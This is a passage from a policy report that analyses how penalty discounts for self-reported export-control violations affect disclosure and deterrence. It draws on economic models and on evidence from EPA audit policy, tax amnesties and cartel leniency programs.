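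Even among the known cases, the conduct varies too much for a reliable comparison. TE Connectivity, an electronics manufacturer, disclosed exports of what BIS called low-level items and still paid $5.8 million, because the buyers had ties to Chinese military electronics programs. That is more than 11 times what GlobalFoundries paid. The cases also reflect where BIS chose to look. Kharon, a research firm, found in May 2026 that almost every chip-related case BIS had brought that year involved SMIC.

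A fair test of how disclosure affects penalties would compare two similar violations, one disclosed and one not, under the same rules and with the same kind of buyer. Bosch and Seagate come close, since both violated the same rule by selling foreign-made components to Huawei, but BIS rewrote its penalty guidelines between their settlements.

### Higher penalties in 2026

The four 2026 penalties in the table total about $291 million, which is less than Seagate paid in 2023. Applied Materials accounts for 87 percent of that total. Because the rise in enforcement depends so heavily on one settlement, it could easily reverse the following year.

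The end of the caps is a more lasting change. Bosch paid more than two and a half times the old limit on its base penalty, even though it had disclosed. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, presented the settlement as both a warning to comply and an example of the benefits of disclosure (BIS (2026)). Companies that remember the old caps may find those benefits harder to believe in.

Congressman Self's bill would raise the statutory maximum from twice the transaction value to four times. In a case like that of Applied Materials, the maximum would rise from $252.5 million to $505 million, and the ceiling for an egregious case with disclosure would rise from $126 million to $252.5 million. Bosch's ceiling would stay at $36 million, because BIS bases the penalty in non-egregious cases on the transaction value, not the statutory maximum.

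The bill would therefore double what a company can save by disclosing a clearly egregious case. But it could discourage disclosure by a company that is unsure how BIS will judge its conduct. The penalty ceiling for a disclosed egregious case is now the same as for an undisclosed careless one. Under the bill, it would be twice the ceiling for the undisclosed careless case, so a company with embarrassing emails would risk more by sending them to BIS.

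## When a discount brings honest reports and when it rewards delay

The published cases cannot show whether leniency makes companies more honest, but economic theory can show when a discount gives them a reason to report. A company gains by reporting if the reduced fine is less than the full fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. But a company that knows about the discount in advance can break the rules, wait, and report only if discovery starts to look likely.

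### Why an agency can afford a discount

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies risk-neutral offenders, meaning those who care only about their average losses. If such a firm faces a full fine of F and a chance p of being discovered, staying silent costs it pF on average, so it will report if the reduced fine is no more than pF. With a $10 million full fine and a 20 percent chance of discovery, the firm will report if the reduced fine is $2 million or less.

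A reduced fine of exactly $2 million gets firms to report without encouraging violations. In this model a firm breaks the rules if it gains at least as much as it expects to lose, and it expects to lose $2 million whether it reports or not. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any enforcement system without self-reporting, there is a cheaper one with self-reporting in which the same offenders break the rules. It saves money because the enforcer doesn't have to examine those who confess.

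Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have broken the rules and an agency inspects one firm in five. Without self-reporting, it makes 200 inspections and finds about 20 violators. If all 100 violators report themselves because doing so cuts their fine to a fifth of the full amount, the agency makes 180 inspections, one for every five of the other 900 firms, and knows about all 100 violations. It has to keep inspecting even though none of the 900 has broken the rules, because the violators reported only for fear of inspection.

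The economist Arun Malik, writing about polluters in 1993, had independently analyzed how self-reporting saves on audits. The saving can disappear if collecting fines is expensive. In the example, the agency makes 20 fewer inspections but collects 80 more fines, so it saves money only if an inspection costs more than four times as much as collecting a fine.

Early reports can also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that polluters who stay silent clean up only if the authorities catch them. In export control, the equivalent of cleaning up is recovering a server before the wrong customer uses it.

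Kaplow and Shavell found a further advantage when offenders dislike risk, because such offenders will pay somewhat more than pF to replace a gamble with a known penalty. US export and sanctions agencies give up part of this advantage by keeping their penalties unpredictable.

### How likely discovery has to be

The lowest chance of discovery at which reporting pays is the reduced fine divided by the full fine. If disclosure only halves the fine, a risk-neutral firm reports if it thinks discovery is at least as likely as not. The threshold changes if the firm expects BIS to judge its case differently after a disclosure. Using the ceilings in BIS's penalty table, the possibilities are:

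| Fine if BIS finds the violation | Fine if the firm reports it | Chance of discovery at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction value | Half the transaction value | 50% |
| Twice the transaction value | Transaction value | 50% |
| Twice the transaction value | Half the transaction value | 25% |
| Transaction value | Transaction value | 100% |

The 25 percent threshold applies to a firm that expects BIS to call its case egregious if investigators find the violation, but not if the firm reports it. BIS does not promise that reporting will keep a case from being called egregious. The last row describes a firm whose own emails would make its case egregious, so it gains nothing by reporting unless discovery is certain.

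Fines are only part of what a firm has to weigh. Suppose a firm made a $10 million illegal sale, for which it would pay $10 million if BIS found it and $5 million if it reported. Adding some invented but plausible costs changes the threshold as follows:

| Other costs | Total cost of reporting | Total cost of discovery | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Prosecution, at an average cost of $10 million, only after discovery | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
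| A $2 million internal inquiry in either case | $7 million | $12 million | 58% |
| $3 million of lost business in either case | $8 million | $13 million | 62% |
| All of these | $10 million | $25 million | 40% |

The threat of prosecution makes reporting more attractive, as long as disclosure removes it. The inquiry and the damage to the firm's reputation make reporting less attractive, even though they are the same after a report as after discovery, because a firm that reports is certain to bear them. If BIS would close a disclosed case with an unpublished letter, the firm might lose business only after discovery, and the threshold would fall to 38 percent.

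Since most companies that disclose to BIS pay no fine, the firm in the example might put its chance of a $5 million fine after disclosure at one in five. Reporting would then cost it $1 million on average, and the threshold would be 10 percent. But the firm would also have to allow for the chance of escaping a fine if it stayed silent and was caught, since BIS closes some of the cases it finds itself without imposing one.

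The relevant chance of discovery may be higher than the government's usual success rate. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) uses the chance that the government will find a violation the firm has already found. An internal investigation produces interview notes, spreadsheets and employees who know what happened, and investigators can obtain much of that evidence. In one of the paper's examples, this chance is 80 percent, so a discount of 20 percent would be enough to make reporting worthwhile.

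Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some offenders stay silent anyway. The discount may be too small, or offenders may underestimate the risk, not know that they have broken a rule, or have good reason to think that nobody will find out. The last reason is a problem for chip controls, because a company that sold through three front companies in different countries knows better than BIS how hard the sale would be to trace.

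### Cheaper violations

A discount that is too small brings no reports but does little harm, while one that is too large lowers the penalty a firm can expect for breaking the rules, because the firm can plan to violate them and then report. Economists call this a dilution of deterrence.

No single discount is right for every firm, because firms differ in how likely they are to be discovered. Suppose the full fine is $10 million and the reduced fine is $5 million. A firm with a 20 percent chance of discovery stays silent, since silence costs it $2 million on average. A firm with an 80 percent chance reports, which cuts its expected loss from $8 million to $5 million. If the illegal sale would earn that firm $6 million, the discount makes an otherwise unprofitable sale profitable on average. The agency has then reduced the fine for a firm it would probably have caught anyway, and it still gets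 no report from the other firm.

It can avoid this by raising the fine for silence instead of lowering the fine for disclosure. If silent firms pay $20 million and firms that report pay the old fine of $10 million, the threshold is still 50 percent, but no firm expects to lose less than before. BIS's surcharge for deliberate silence works in a similar way. Arlen and Kraakman also favor a high penalty, reduced but still substantial for firms that monitor their staff and report what they find. The statutory maximum limits this approach, and so does the firm's wealth, because a fine that a firm cannot pay does not deter it.

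Paying firms to report their own employees' violations would be even riskier. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a firm might encourage misconduct to profit from it and then collect the reward.

### Waiting to see whether discovery becomes likely

A company can also choose when to report. Suppose a company knowingly makes an illegal sale that earns it $4 million. The fine is $10 million if BIS discovers the sale and $5 million if the company reports it first. The chance of discovery in the first year is 10 percent. At the start of the second year, there is an even chance that foreign police will raid a warehouse that handled the goods. The chance of discovery that year rises to 60 percent if they do and stays at 10 percent otherwise. After the second year, the company no longer risks a fine.

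| What the company does | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Reports immediately | $5 million |
| Stays silent for both years | $4.15 million |
| Waits, and reports only if there is a raid | $3.7 million |

The company pays least by waiting to see whether there is a raid. If there is a raid, silence would cost $6 million on average, so the company reports and pays $5 million. If there is no raid, silence costs only $1 million on average, so it doesn't report. A report made after a raid is a late confession, meaning a disclosure by someone who knew of the violation and waited until discovery looked likely or they had already benefited.

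In this example, the discount rewards delay and also makes the sale itself profitable. Without the discount, the company would expect to lose $4.15 million on a sale that earns $4 million, so it would not make the sale. With the discount, it expects to lose $3.7 million, which leaves an expected gain of $300,000.

The company can gain by waiting because the raid may never happen. If it knew a raid was coming, waiting would cost $5.5 million on average, and it would do better to report immediately. Otherwise, it gains by waiting unless it thinks the chance of a raid is above about 86 percent. If it could also make an extra $1 million in profit from illegal sales in the meantime, delay would be worthwhile even if the raid were certain.

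Late confessions still have some value to the government. If the company makes the sale, BIS learns of it 41.5 percent of the time without the discount and 59.5 percent of the time with it, because the discount leads the company to report after every raid unless BIS has already caught it. An agency that badly wants to know where the goods went may accept some loss of deterrence in exchange, although there would be no goods to trace if the company had been deterred from making the sale.

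### Ways to discourage delay

One remedy is a discount that shrinks with time. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a confession should earn a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. Suppose the discount in the example fell from 50 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the second. The company would no longer report after a raid, because the reduced penalty of $8 million is more than the $6 million that silence would cost on average. But it would not report early either, because an immediate report would still cost $5 million, which is more than the $4.15 million average cost of silence at that point.

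To get an early report, the agency has to raise the first discount as well as lower the second. With 59 percent off in the first year and 40 percent off in the second, the company reports immediately and pays $4.1 million. That is slightly less than staying silent would cost but more than the $4 million the sale earns, so the company would not make the sale in the first place.

The agency also has to decide when to start counting the time a company takes to report. If it starts on the date of the violation, a company that has only just discovered an old mistake gets the smaller discount. If it starts when the company learned of the violation, the agency has to find out when that was, which is hard when a company has missed warnings for years, as Bosch did.

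A prior-knowledge bar is another remedy. If the raid triggered the bar immediately, the company would gain nothing by waiting to report. But its average penalty for staying silent would return to $4.15 million, so it would still prefer silence to paying $5 million at the start. The bar also does not prevent a late confession if the company hears of the raid before US officials do.

Uncertainty about the bar has a similar effect. After a raid, the company in the example will stay silent if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that it is too late for the discount. This makes planned delay less attractive, but it also deters a company from reporting a violation it discovered only because of the raid.

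The agency can also take away the company's profit. Suppose the company has to surrender the $4 million and pay the fine whether it reports the sale or BIS discovers it. The average cost of silence rises to $5.81 million, so the sale is no longer profitable. But after a raid, reporting now costs $9 million and silence costs an average of $8.4 million, so a company that has already made the sale will keep quiet.

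The result changes if a company that reports has to surrender its profit but pays no fine, as can happen when prosecutors decline to charge it. The company then reports if it is raided, but it still gains by waiting, because waiting costs it $3.83 million on average. It gives the profit back after a raid, but keeps everything if there is no raid and nobody discovers the sale.

### A race between culprits

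Illegal exports often involve several companies, and an agency can offer the largest discount to the first one that reports. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier (2018) show that if there are two culprits and the first to report pays less than the second, any culprit who reports will do so immediately. If the second pays less, both will delay as long as they can.

In one of their examples, each culprit has a 20 percent chance of being discovered if both stay silent, and so expects to pay 20 percent of the full fine. If one reports, the chance of catching the other rises to 75 percent. The agency charges the first to report 20 percent of the full fine and the second all of it. Both now rush to report, with an even chance of being first, so leniency triples the fine each expects to pay, to 60 percent of the full amount.

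When the first report provides weaker evidence, the agency has to give the second culprit a discount too. In the example, if a report raises the other culprit's chance of discovery to only 40 percent, the best policy is for the first culprit to pay 20 percent of the fine and the second to pay 60 percent. Each then expects to pay 40 percent, still twice as much as without leniency.

The same policy can prevent delay in the two-year example. Suppose a distributor took part in the sale and faces the same fines. A report by either company gives BIS a 75 percent chance of catching the other. The first to report gets 60 percent off and pays $4 million, while the second pays $10 million. If both companies wait and there is a raid, they will race to report, and each will expect to pay $7 million. This raises the average cost of waiting to $4.6 million, so each would rather report now for $4 million.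 Both therefore report in the first year, and each expects to pay $7 million, compared with $4.15 million if BIS offered no leniency.

A race to report first is the only remedy for delay in which a discount makes violations more expensive, but it requires a second culprit who knows about the violation and wants American leniency. A clerk's mistake at a single company creates no race, and neither does a smuggling scheme whose other participants are in China and do not expect the United States to punish them.

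Moderate leniency can even make some illegal deals workable, according to work by the economists Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo that Landeo and Spier cite. For example, a seller might refuse to ship first because it doesn't trust the buyer to pay. If the seller can report the deal in return for a reduced penalty, it can use the threat of reporting to make the buyer pay.

### When looking for violations costs more than ignoring them

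These examples assume that the company knows about the violation. Often it has to search for violations, and what it finds can increase its liability. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman later illustrated it with numbers.

In their example, a firm that does not monitor its employees has five offenses, each with a one-in-five chance of discovery, so it expects to pay one fine. If it monitors them, some employees behave better and the number of offenses falls to three, but the chance of discovering each one rises to one in two. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It is therefore better off not monitoring, and a larger fine makes monitoring even more expensive by comparison.

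A discount can correct this if it is large enough. Suppose the monitoring firm reports each offense it discovers and pays half the fine. Its expected penalty falls from one and a half fines to three-quarters of one. Without monitoring it would expect to pay one fine, so it will monitor if doing so costs less than a quarter of a fine. Even if monitoring cost nothing, the firm would gain from it only if the discount were more than a third. An agency that sets the discount only to attract reports may therefore set it too low to make firms monitor.

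Employees may also doubt that the firm will carry out the monitoring it announces. Once the threat has reduced the number of offenses to three, a firm facing fixed fines saves money by skipping the monitoring, because it then expects to pay only three-fifths of a fine. Employees can work this out, so they may ignore the threat. Arlen and Kraakman propose punishing the failure to monitor as well as the offense, which gives the firm a reason to carry out its audits even after the threat of them has reduced offenses.

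This solution requires the agency to judge whether a firm looked hard enough. Protecting audit records from use in court would avoid that judgment, and some US states have done this for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman object that the protection also stops the government from using the records against guilty employees.

### Firms that knew and firms that did not

A company that breaks a rule by mistake does not plan to use the discount, so the discount is less likely to encourage the violation. It can still make the company less careful, because the company has less to lose from an error. But once the company discovers the mistake, it faces the same choice between reporting and staying silent as a company that broke the rule on purpose.

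However, the company with the honest mistake may need a very large discount. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 10 percent, it will report only if the agency takes at least 90 percent off. Offering the same terms to a company that planned its violation would be a mistake, because they could encourage violations even if they produced prompt reports. In the two-year example, that company would report immediately and pay $1 million, but it would keep the other $3 million of its profit.

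*Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) models both deliberate and accidental violations. In the model, firms audit, repair and disclose more when reporting earns them gentler enforcement in the future. Such a reward would suit a company that made an honest mistake and expects to follow the rules. But a company that plans further violations may value it even more, because fewer inspections would make those violations harder to find.

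One rule can work for both kinds of company if it treats them differently according to what they knew and when. Suppose the agency takes 90 percent off the fine for a company that reports promptly after learning of a violation, gives no discount to one that knew and waited, and makes both give up their profits from the violation. In the two-year example, a company that discovers an honest mistake in the first year and reports it immediately pays a $1 million fine and gives up $4 million of profit, for a total of $5 million. Staying silent would cost it $5.81 million on average, so it reports.

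A company that planned the sale would pay the same $5 million if it reported immediately. It would have earned $4 million from the sale, so it would end up $1 million worse off than if it had obeyed the law. If it stayed silent, it would be $1.81 million worse off on average. The company therefore has no reason to make the sale under this rule, even though the discount is much larger than before.

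In this example, a company that has found a mistake will report it promptly if it thinks the agency has more than about an 18 percent chance of proving that it waited, so the agency does not need to identify every late report. Prosecutors already require prompt reporting, but OFAC does not.

The rule is easier to exploit when a violation brings benefits that do not appear in the company's accounts. If the sale also secured a customer worth another $2 million, a company that planned the violation could report it immediately, give up the $4 million profit, pay the $1 million fine and still gain $1 million. The discounted fine therefore has to be larger than any benefit the agency cannot measure and take back.

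## What pollution, tax and cartel programs show

Researchers have measured how leniency affects polluters, tax evaders and price-fixing companies, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test on exporters. Polluters report themselves in return for smaller fines, but mostly for paperwork violations. Evidence from cartels suggests that leniency can deter violations when one culprit's confession exposes the others, while research on offshore tax evasion suggests that it can also encourage violations.

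### How the EPA rewards polluters for reporting

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a program, the Audit Policy, that works much like the rule just described. EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. The "gravity" part punishes the violation, and the other part recovers the money the firm saved by breaking the law, for instance by delaying the purchase of pollution controls. A firm that meets the policy's nine conditions, which include prompt reporting, pays none of the gravity part, but EPA can still collect the other part.

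To qualify, the firm must:

- find the violation through an audit or a compliance system;
- find it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already requires;
- tell EPA in writing within 21 days of finding it;
- do so before a regulator would probably have found it anyway, including through a third party's tip;
- correct it, in most cases within 60 days;
- take steps to stop it happening again;
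- have no similar violation in the last few years;
- have caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broken no existing order or settlement;
- cooperate with EPA.

A firm that meets every condition except the first gets 75 percent off the gravity part of the penalty. EPA (2021) treats the policy as enforcement discretion that gives firms no legal rights, so it is not a true safe harbor. But a firm can predict its discount much better from this policy than from BIS's penalty table.

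The 21-day deadline requires a rule for when the clock starts. Under EPA's *Audit Policy Interpretive Guidance* (1997), which the agency has since replaced, a firm had to report once the facts gave an objectively reasonable basis for thinking that it might have broken the rules. EPA still expected a report if the facts were clear but the law was open to different readings. Under that test, the agency doesn't have to prove what managers believed. If BIS had applied the test to Bosch, the contractor's warnings of September 2020 might have started the clock, four years before the sales stopped.

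Under the same guidance, a firm that filed a required form late got no discount unless it also told EPA that it had, or might have, committed a violation.

EPA's original deadline was ten days. FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* reports that 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, and that about half of those met every other condition. EPA extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000. A short deadline makes it harder for firms to wait and see whether they are likely to be caught, but the ten-day limit also excluded firms that otherwise qualified.

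Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. That is about 1,100 a year, compared with the roughly 1.1 million facilities EPA regulated in 2005. It is unclear from the total how many would have reported without a penalty discount.

### Why most disclosures concern paperwork

EPA presented the number of disclosures as a sign of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined how serious the disclosed violations were. They compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases EPA brought in the ordinary way in the same years.

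| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Emissions and other violations | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in court cases |

More than half of the disclosed violations were of a single provision, which requires firms to notify the authorities about hazardous substances. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of those violations were failures to report batteries containing sulfuric acid. Firms rarely disclosed unauthorized discharges into water, the violation EPA pursued most often in administrative cases.

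Thirty-five of the 137 cases, including GTE's, account for about nine-tenths of the violations. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, more than 70 percent of the disclosures still concerned reporting.

EPA's cases reflect what its inspectors look for, which weakens the comparison. If inspectors concentrate on smokestacks and drains, paperwork errors will be rarer in their cases than among all violations, and the disclosures may be closer to the true mix than the table suggests. The difference in fines is harder to explain this way, because it usually persists within a single law. Under the main hazardous-waste law, the average fine was $468 for a disclosed violation and $20,537 for one in an administrative case.

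For export controls, the most important explanation is the design of the discount. A firm that reports pays only the part of the penalty that recovers its savings, (1 − x)F, where F is the full penalty and x is the gravity share of it. A firm that stays silent pays pF on average, where p is the chance of discovery. Reporting therefore costs the firm less when x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of F.

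GTE had saved only $52,264 by not sending in its notices, while the gravity part of its penalty was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total. On those terms, a firm gains by reporting if the chance of discovery is above about 2 percent. A factory that had saved $600,000 by not installing a filter and faced a gravity penalty of $400,000 would gain by reporting only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 60 percent. Taking back the gains from a violation keeps the discount from rewarding deliberate offenders, but it also gives firms the least reason to report their most profitable violations. An exporter that must surrender its profit on a large chip sale would likewise have little reason to report unless it thought discovery was likely.

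Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly because they knew the two parts of the penalty in only a few cases. They also suggest that some firms disclose small violations as decoys, hoping that EPA will search less hard for large ones. Other firms may not disclose emissions because doing so could help private parties sue them.

EPA acknowledged in 2008 that many of the reported violations were minor paperwork problems, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Between 1995 and 2020 it refused relief on grounds of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, most likely because firms with such violations seldom applied, though EPA may also have missed some. Its inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls for spotting criminal conduct and imminent hazards among the disclosures in its online system, the National Law Review reports.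 BIS's fast track for minor violations carries the same risk of missing serious cases, because it also lets firms decide how serious their own violations are.

### Do inspections prompt firms to report?

The models of penalty discounts predict that firms will report more when they fear discovery more. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) tested this with data on Audit Policy disclosures. It found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The immunity result is some of the most direct evidence that more lenient treatment increases reporting. Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* also found more disclosures among facilities that regulators inspected often.

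Stretesky's *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies whose violations the government had discovered, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage self-policing. Large companies disclosed more than small ones, and mostly reported paperwork violations, as in Pfaff and Sanchirico's data.

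The choice of comparison group may explain the conflicting findings. Firms that the government has caught are likely to be firms that it inspects. If inspections also prompt disclosures, then both the firms that disclosed and the firms that were caught will have been inspected often, and comparing them will show little difference in inspections. That comparison addresses how firms that confess differ from firms that get caught. An agency deciding whether to send out more inspectors needs to know how inspections affect firms in general, so Short and Toffel's findings are more useful to it.

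Those findings are also consistent with some firms disclosing only because they expect to be caught. A firm that reports shortly after an inspection may have found the problem because the visit prompted it to search more carefully, but it may also have known for years and decided that the next inspector would find it. The 21-day rule is supposed to exclude a firm that already knew, but it can do so only if EPA can tell when the firm first had the facts.

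EPA may soon show what happens when the threat of enforcement weakens. Fish and Walkley (2026) report in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* that on December 5, 2025, EPA's acting enforcement chief told staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement. The new approach relies on firms to audit and report themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance-First Enforcement Policy* says some analysts fear it will reduce accountability. If Short and Toffel are right, it could also lead firms to disclose fewer violations.

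### Do disclosers behave better afterward?

A disclosure is more valuable if it comes from a firm that is trying to comply. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also moved enforcement resources away from these firms, and the results suggest this was justified.

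In an earlier version that describes the method in detail, Toffel and Short (2008) matched each of 688 facilities that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had disclosed a violation with facilities in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities. They then tracked accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, for up to five years at the facilities required to report them.

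After disclosing, facilities had about 20 percent fewer accidental releases than expected from the comparison group, or roughly 0.35 fewer a year against an earlier average of 1.7. The improvement was concentrated among facilities with no citations in the year of the disclosure or the two years before it. Their releases fell by 23 percent. Among facilities with citations in that period, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily have been due to chance.

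Disclosers with clean records received 23 percent fewer inspections than similar facilities that had not disclosed, but disclosers with past citations saw no measurable reduction. The Audit Policy did not promise disclosers fewer inspections, and some EPA staff told the researchers that a disclosure made them more suspicious.

The study supports the view that many disclosers are honest, but matching cannot rule out hidden differences between disclosers and other plants. For example, a newly hired, conscientious manager may lead a plant both to start disclosing and to stop spilling. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, so the true improvement was larger than 20 percent if better audits led disclosers to record more of their accidents, and smaller if some disclosers became less candid as inspections fell.

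Results from the chemical industry are less encouraging. Among 178 facilities, toxic emissions later followed much the same trend at those that used the Audit Policy as at those that did not, and formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of reductions. In *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, a final report on EPA-funded research, Stretesky also found little sign that the policy improved compliance. These results may be compatible with the more encouraging ones, because an audit can reveal a corroded tank before it bursts without changing how much a plant releases in normal operation.

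For an export agency, the difference between companies with clean and poor records matters more than the average. A first disclosure from a server maker with a good history may justify some trust, but the same disclosure from a company with earlier violations is much weaker evidence of how it will behave. A company that discloses a small violation to hide a large diversion would also benefit greatly from fewer inspections.

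### Discounts and complete immunity

American states have rewarded polluters for reporting their own violations in very different ways, which lets researchers compare reduced penalties with full immunity. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. Some states reduced the gravity part of the penalty on terms like EPA's, while others gave complete immunity to firms that reported themselves. Many granted audit privilege, which protects the contents of a firm's audit from use as evidence.

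Guerrero and Innes controlled for fixed differences between the industries in each state and for nationwide changes from year to year. In their main comparison of the three kinds of law, privilege lowered emissions by about 15.7 percent of the sample average, while complete immunity raised them by about 11.7 percent. When they accounted for the previous year's emissions, the long-run effects were a decrease of 8.1 percent for privilege and an increase of 4.5 percent for immunity. Partial penalty cuts were also associated with lower emissions, though not always at a statistically significant level, and the association was clearest where states offered the cuts only to small businesses.

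This is the best evidence from pollution control that leniency can invite violations. Together with *Coerced Confessions*, it suggests that immunity can increase both reports and pollution, as the theory of diluted deterrence predicts. The finding on privilege also weighs against Arlen and Kraakman, who opposed protecting audit records because the government would lose evidence against guilty employees. In these data, the benefit of extra auditing seems to have outweighed the loss of evidence.

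However, the case against immunity is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Twenty of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege laws. Added together, the two estimates imply that emissions would be about 4 percent lower in a state with both laws than in a state with neither. Immunity looks harmful only when compared with privilege alone, which just four states offered.

The immunity laws also had looser conditions. States that copied EPA's approach set deadlines for reporting and correcting a violation, and required much more information. Most immunity laws did neither, so it is impossible to tell whether pollution rose because firms faced no penalties or because they had no deadlines. A safe harbor with a strict deadline might have worked better. Since firms report their own toxic releases, part of the recorded increase may also have come from more candid reporting under immunity.

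### Tax evaders who come forward

Tax evasion is closer to deliberate smuggling than to a missing battery notice, because people who hide money in a foreign bank usually know they are doing it. In 2009 the United States began offering reduced penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret offshore accounts. Langenmayr (2017), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, used the start of that program to test whether such an offer affects the decision to evade, and found that evasion increased.

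The result is direct evidence that leniency can invite violations, although it comes from one program in an unusual year. The United States was also putting heavy pressure on Swiss banks in 2009, which makes the program's own effect harder to isolate. But that pressure should have discouraged evasion, so it does not obviously explain a rise.

Langenmayr's model also explains why a government might accept some extra evasion. Voluntary disclosure saves administrative costs, so the treasury can end up with more money even if more people cheat. An export agency cannot justify extra violations this way, because its aim is to keep chips away from certain buyers, and collecting a larger fine at lower cost does not recover the chips.

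Repeating a tax amnesty gives taxpayers a reason to wait for the next one. *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties* (Luitel and Sobel, 2007) studied American states that had offered more than one. It found that later amnesties raised less money in the short run than first ones, and that repeating them increased the long-run loss of revenue. BIS's discount is always available, so exporters know they could claim it later, but the risk that the government will learn of the violation first deters them from waiting.

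### Cartels and the race to confess

Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, so every member holds evidence against the rest. Antitrust agencies exploit this by offering full immunity to the first member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European cartel of truck makers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion, with reductions for some based on how early and fully they cooperated.

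That case shows how much a confession can be worth, but a single success can't show how many cartels the policy prevents. Miller (2009) tried to find out in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, using 20 years of American cartel prosecutions. The Justice Department had strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, guaranteeing amnesty to the first company to confess before an investigation began.

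Nobody can count secret cartels, so Miller looked at the timing of discoveries. If leniency works, discoveries should jump at first as members of existing cartels confess, then fall below their old level because fewer companies risk forming new cartels. The prosecutions followed that pattern. Using a model, Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent.

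Those effects are large and contradict the idea that leniency must encourage violations, but they depend on the model. Discoveries could also decline because the surviving cartels had learned to hide better, and a study of one national reform cannot fully separate leniency from other changes in enforcement. BIS's reported rise of nearly 30 percent in significant disclosures covers only the first year, so it cannot show whether a fall followed or what caused it.

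In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that would stay secret in a real market. Bigoni and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, had participants play competing firms that could agree on prices at the risk of a fine. Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels, but the cartels that formed charged higher prices, because participants could punish a partner who cheated by reporting them and triggering a fine. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When the experimenters paid participants for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

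The experiment supports both Landeo and Spier's case for a race to confess and Buccirossi and Spagnolo's warning that leniency can help sustain some illegal deals. Participants played for small sums in a simple market, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size. The result on rewards has some support outside the laboratory. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Nyreröd and Spagnolo, who report that American experience suggests paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

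### How closely these fields resemble chip exports

The evidence suggests that leniency increases tax violations but reduces cartel violations. This difference is consistent with Landeo and Spier's model. A taxpayer with a secret account can often wait without fearing that someone else will claim the discount first, while a cartel member that waits may lose the whole discount to a partner that reports sooner. Pollution programs fall between the two. Most pollution violations have a single violator, but strict deadlines and the recovery of money saved by not complying limit how much that violator can gain by waiting.

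Chip exports share some features with each field:

| Field | Chance of discovery | Who else could expose the violation | Whether the harm can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Low at most sites, though inspectors know where to go | Employees and neighbors | Sometimes, if the firm acts quickly |
| Offshore tax evasion | Low unless a bank shares its records | Banks and advisers | Mostly, by paying the tax with interest |
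| Cartels | Low unless a member confesses | Every other member | Partly, since prices can fall and customers can claim compensation |
| Chip exports | Low once the chips have left the country | Distributors, shippers and buyers, some beyond American reach | Only if the chips come back before anyone uses them |

Chip smuggling is probably less likely to be discovered than pollution. In 2005 EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of its 1.1 million regulated facilities, or roughly 2 percent, and state inspectors visited others. BIS completed only 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, and chips, unlike factories, can be moved to another country under a false name between inspections. By Pfaff and Sanchirico's reasoning, BIS should expect the same tilt toward minor violations in the disclosures it receives, or a stronger one. The number of disclosures would then be a poor measure of how much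 serious diversion BIS was learning about.

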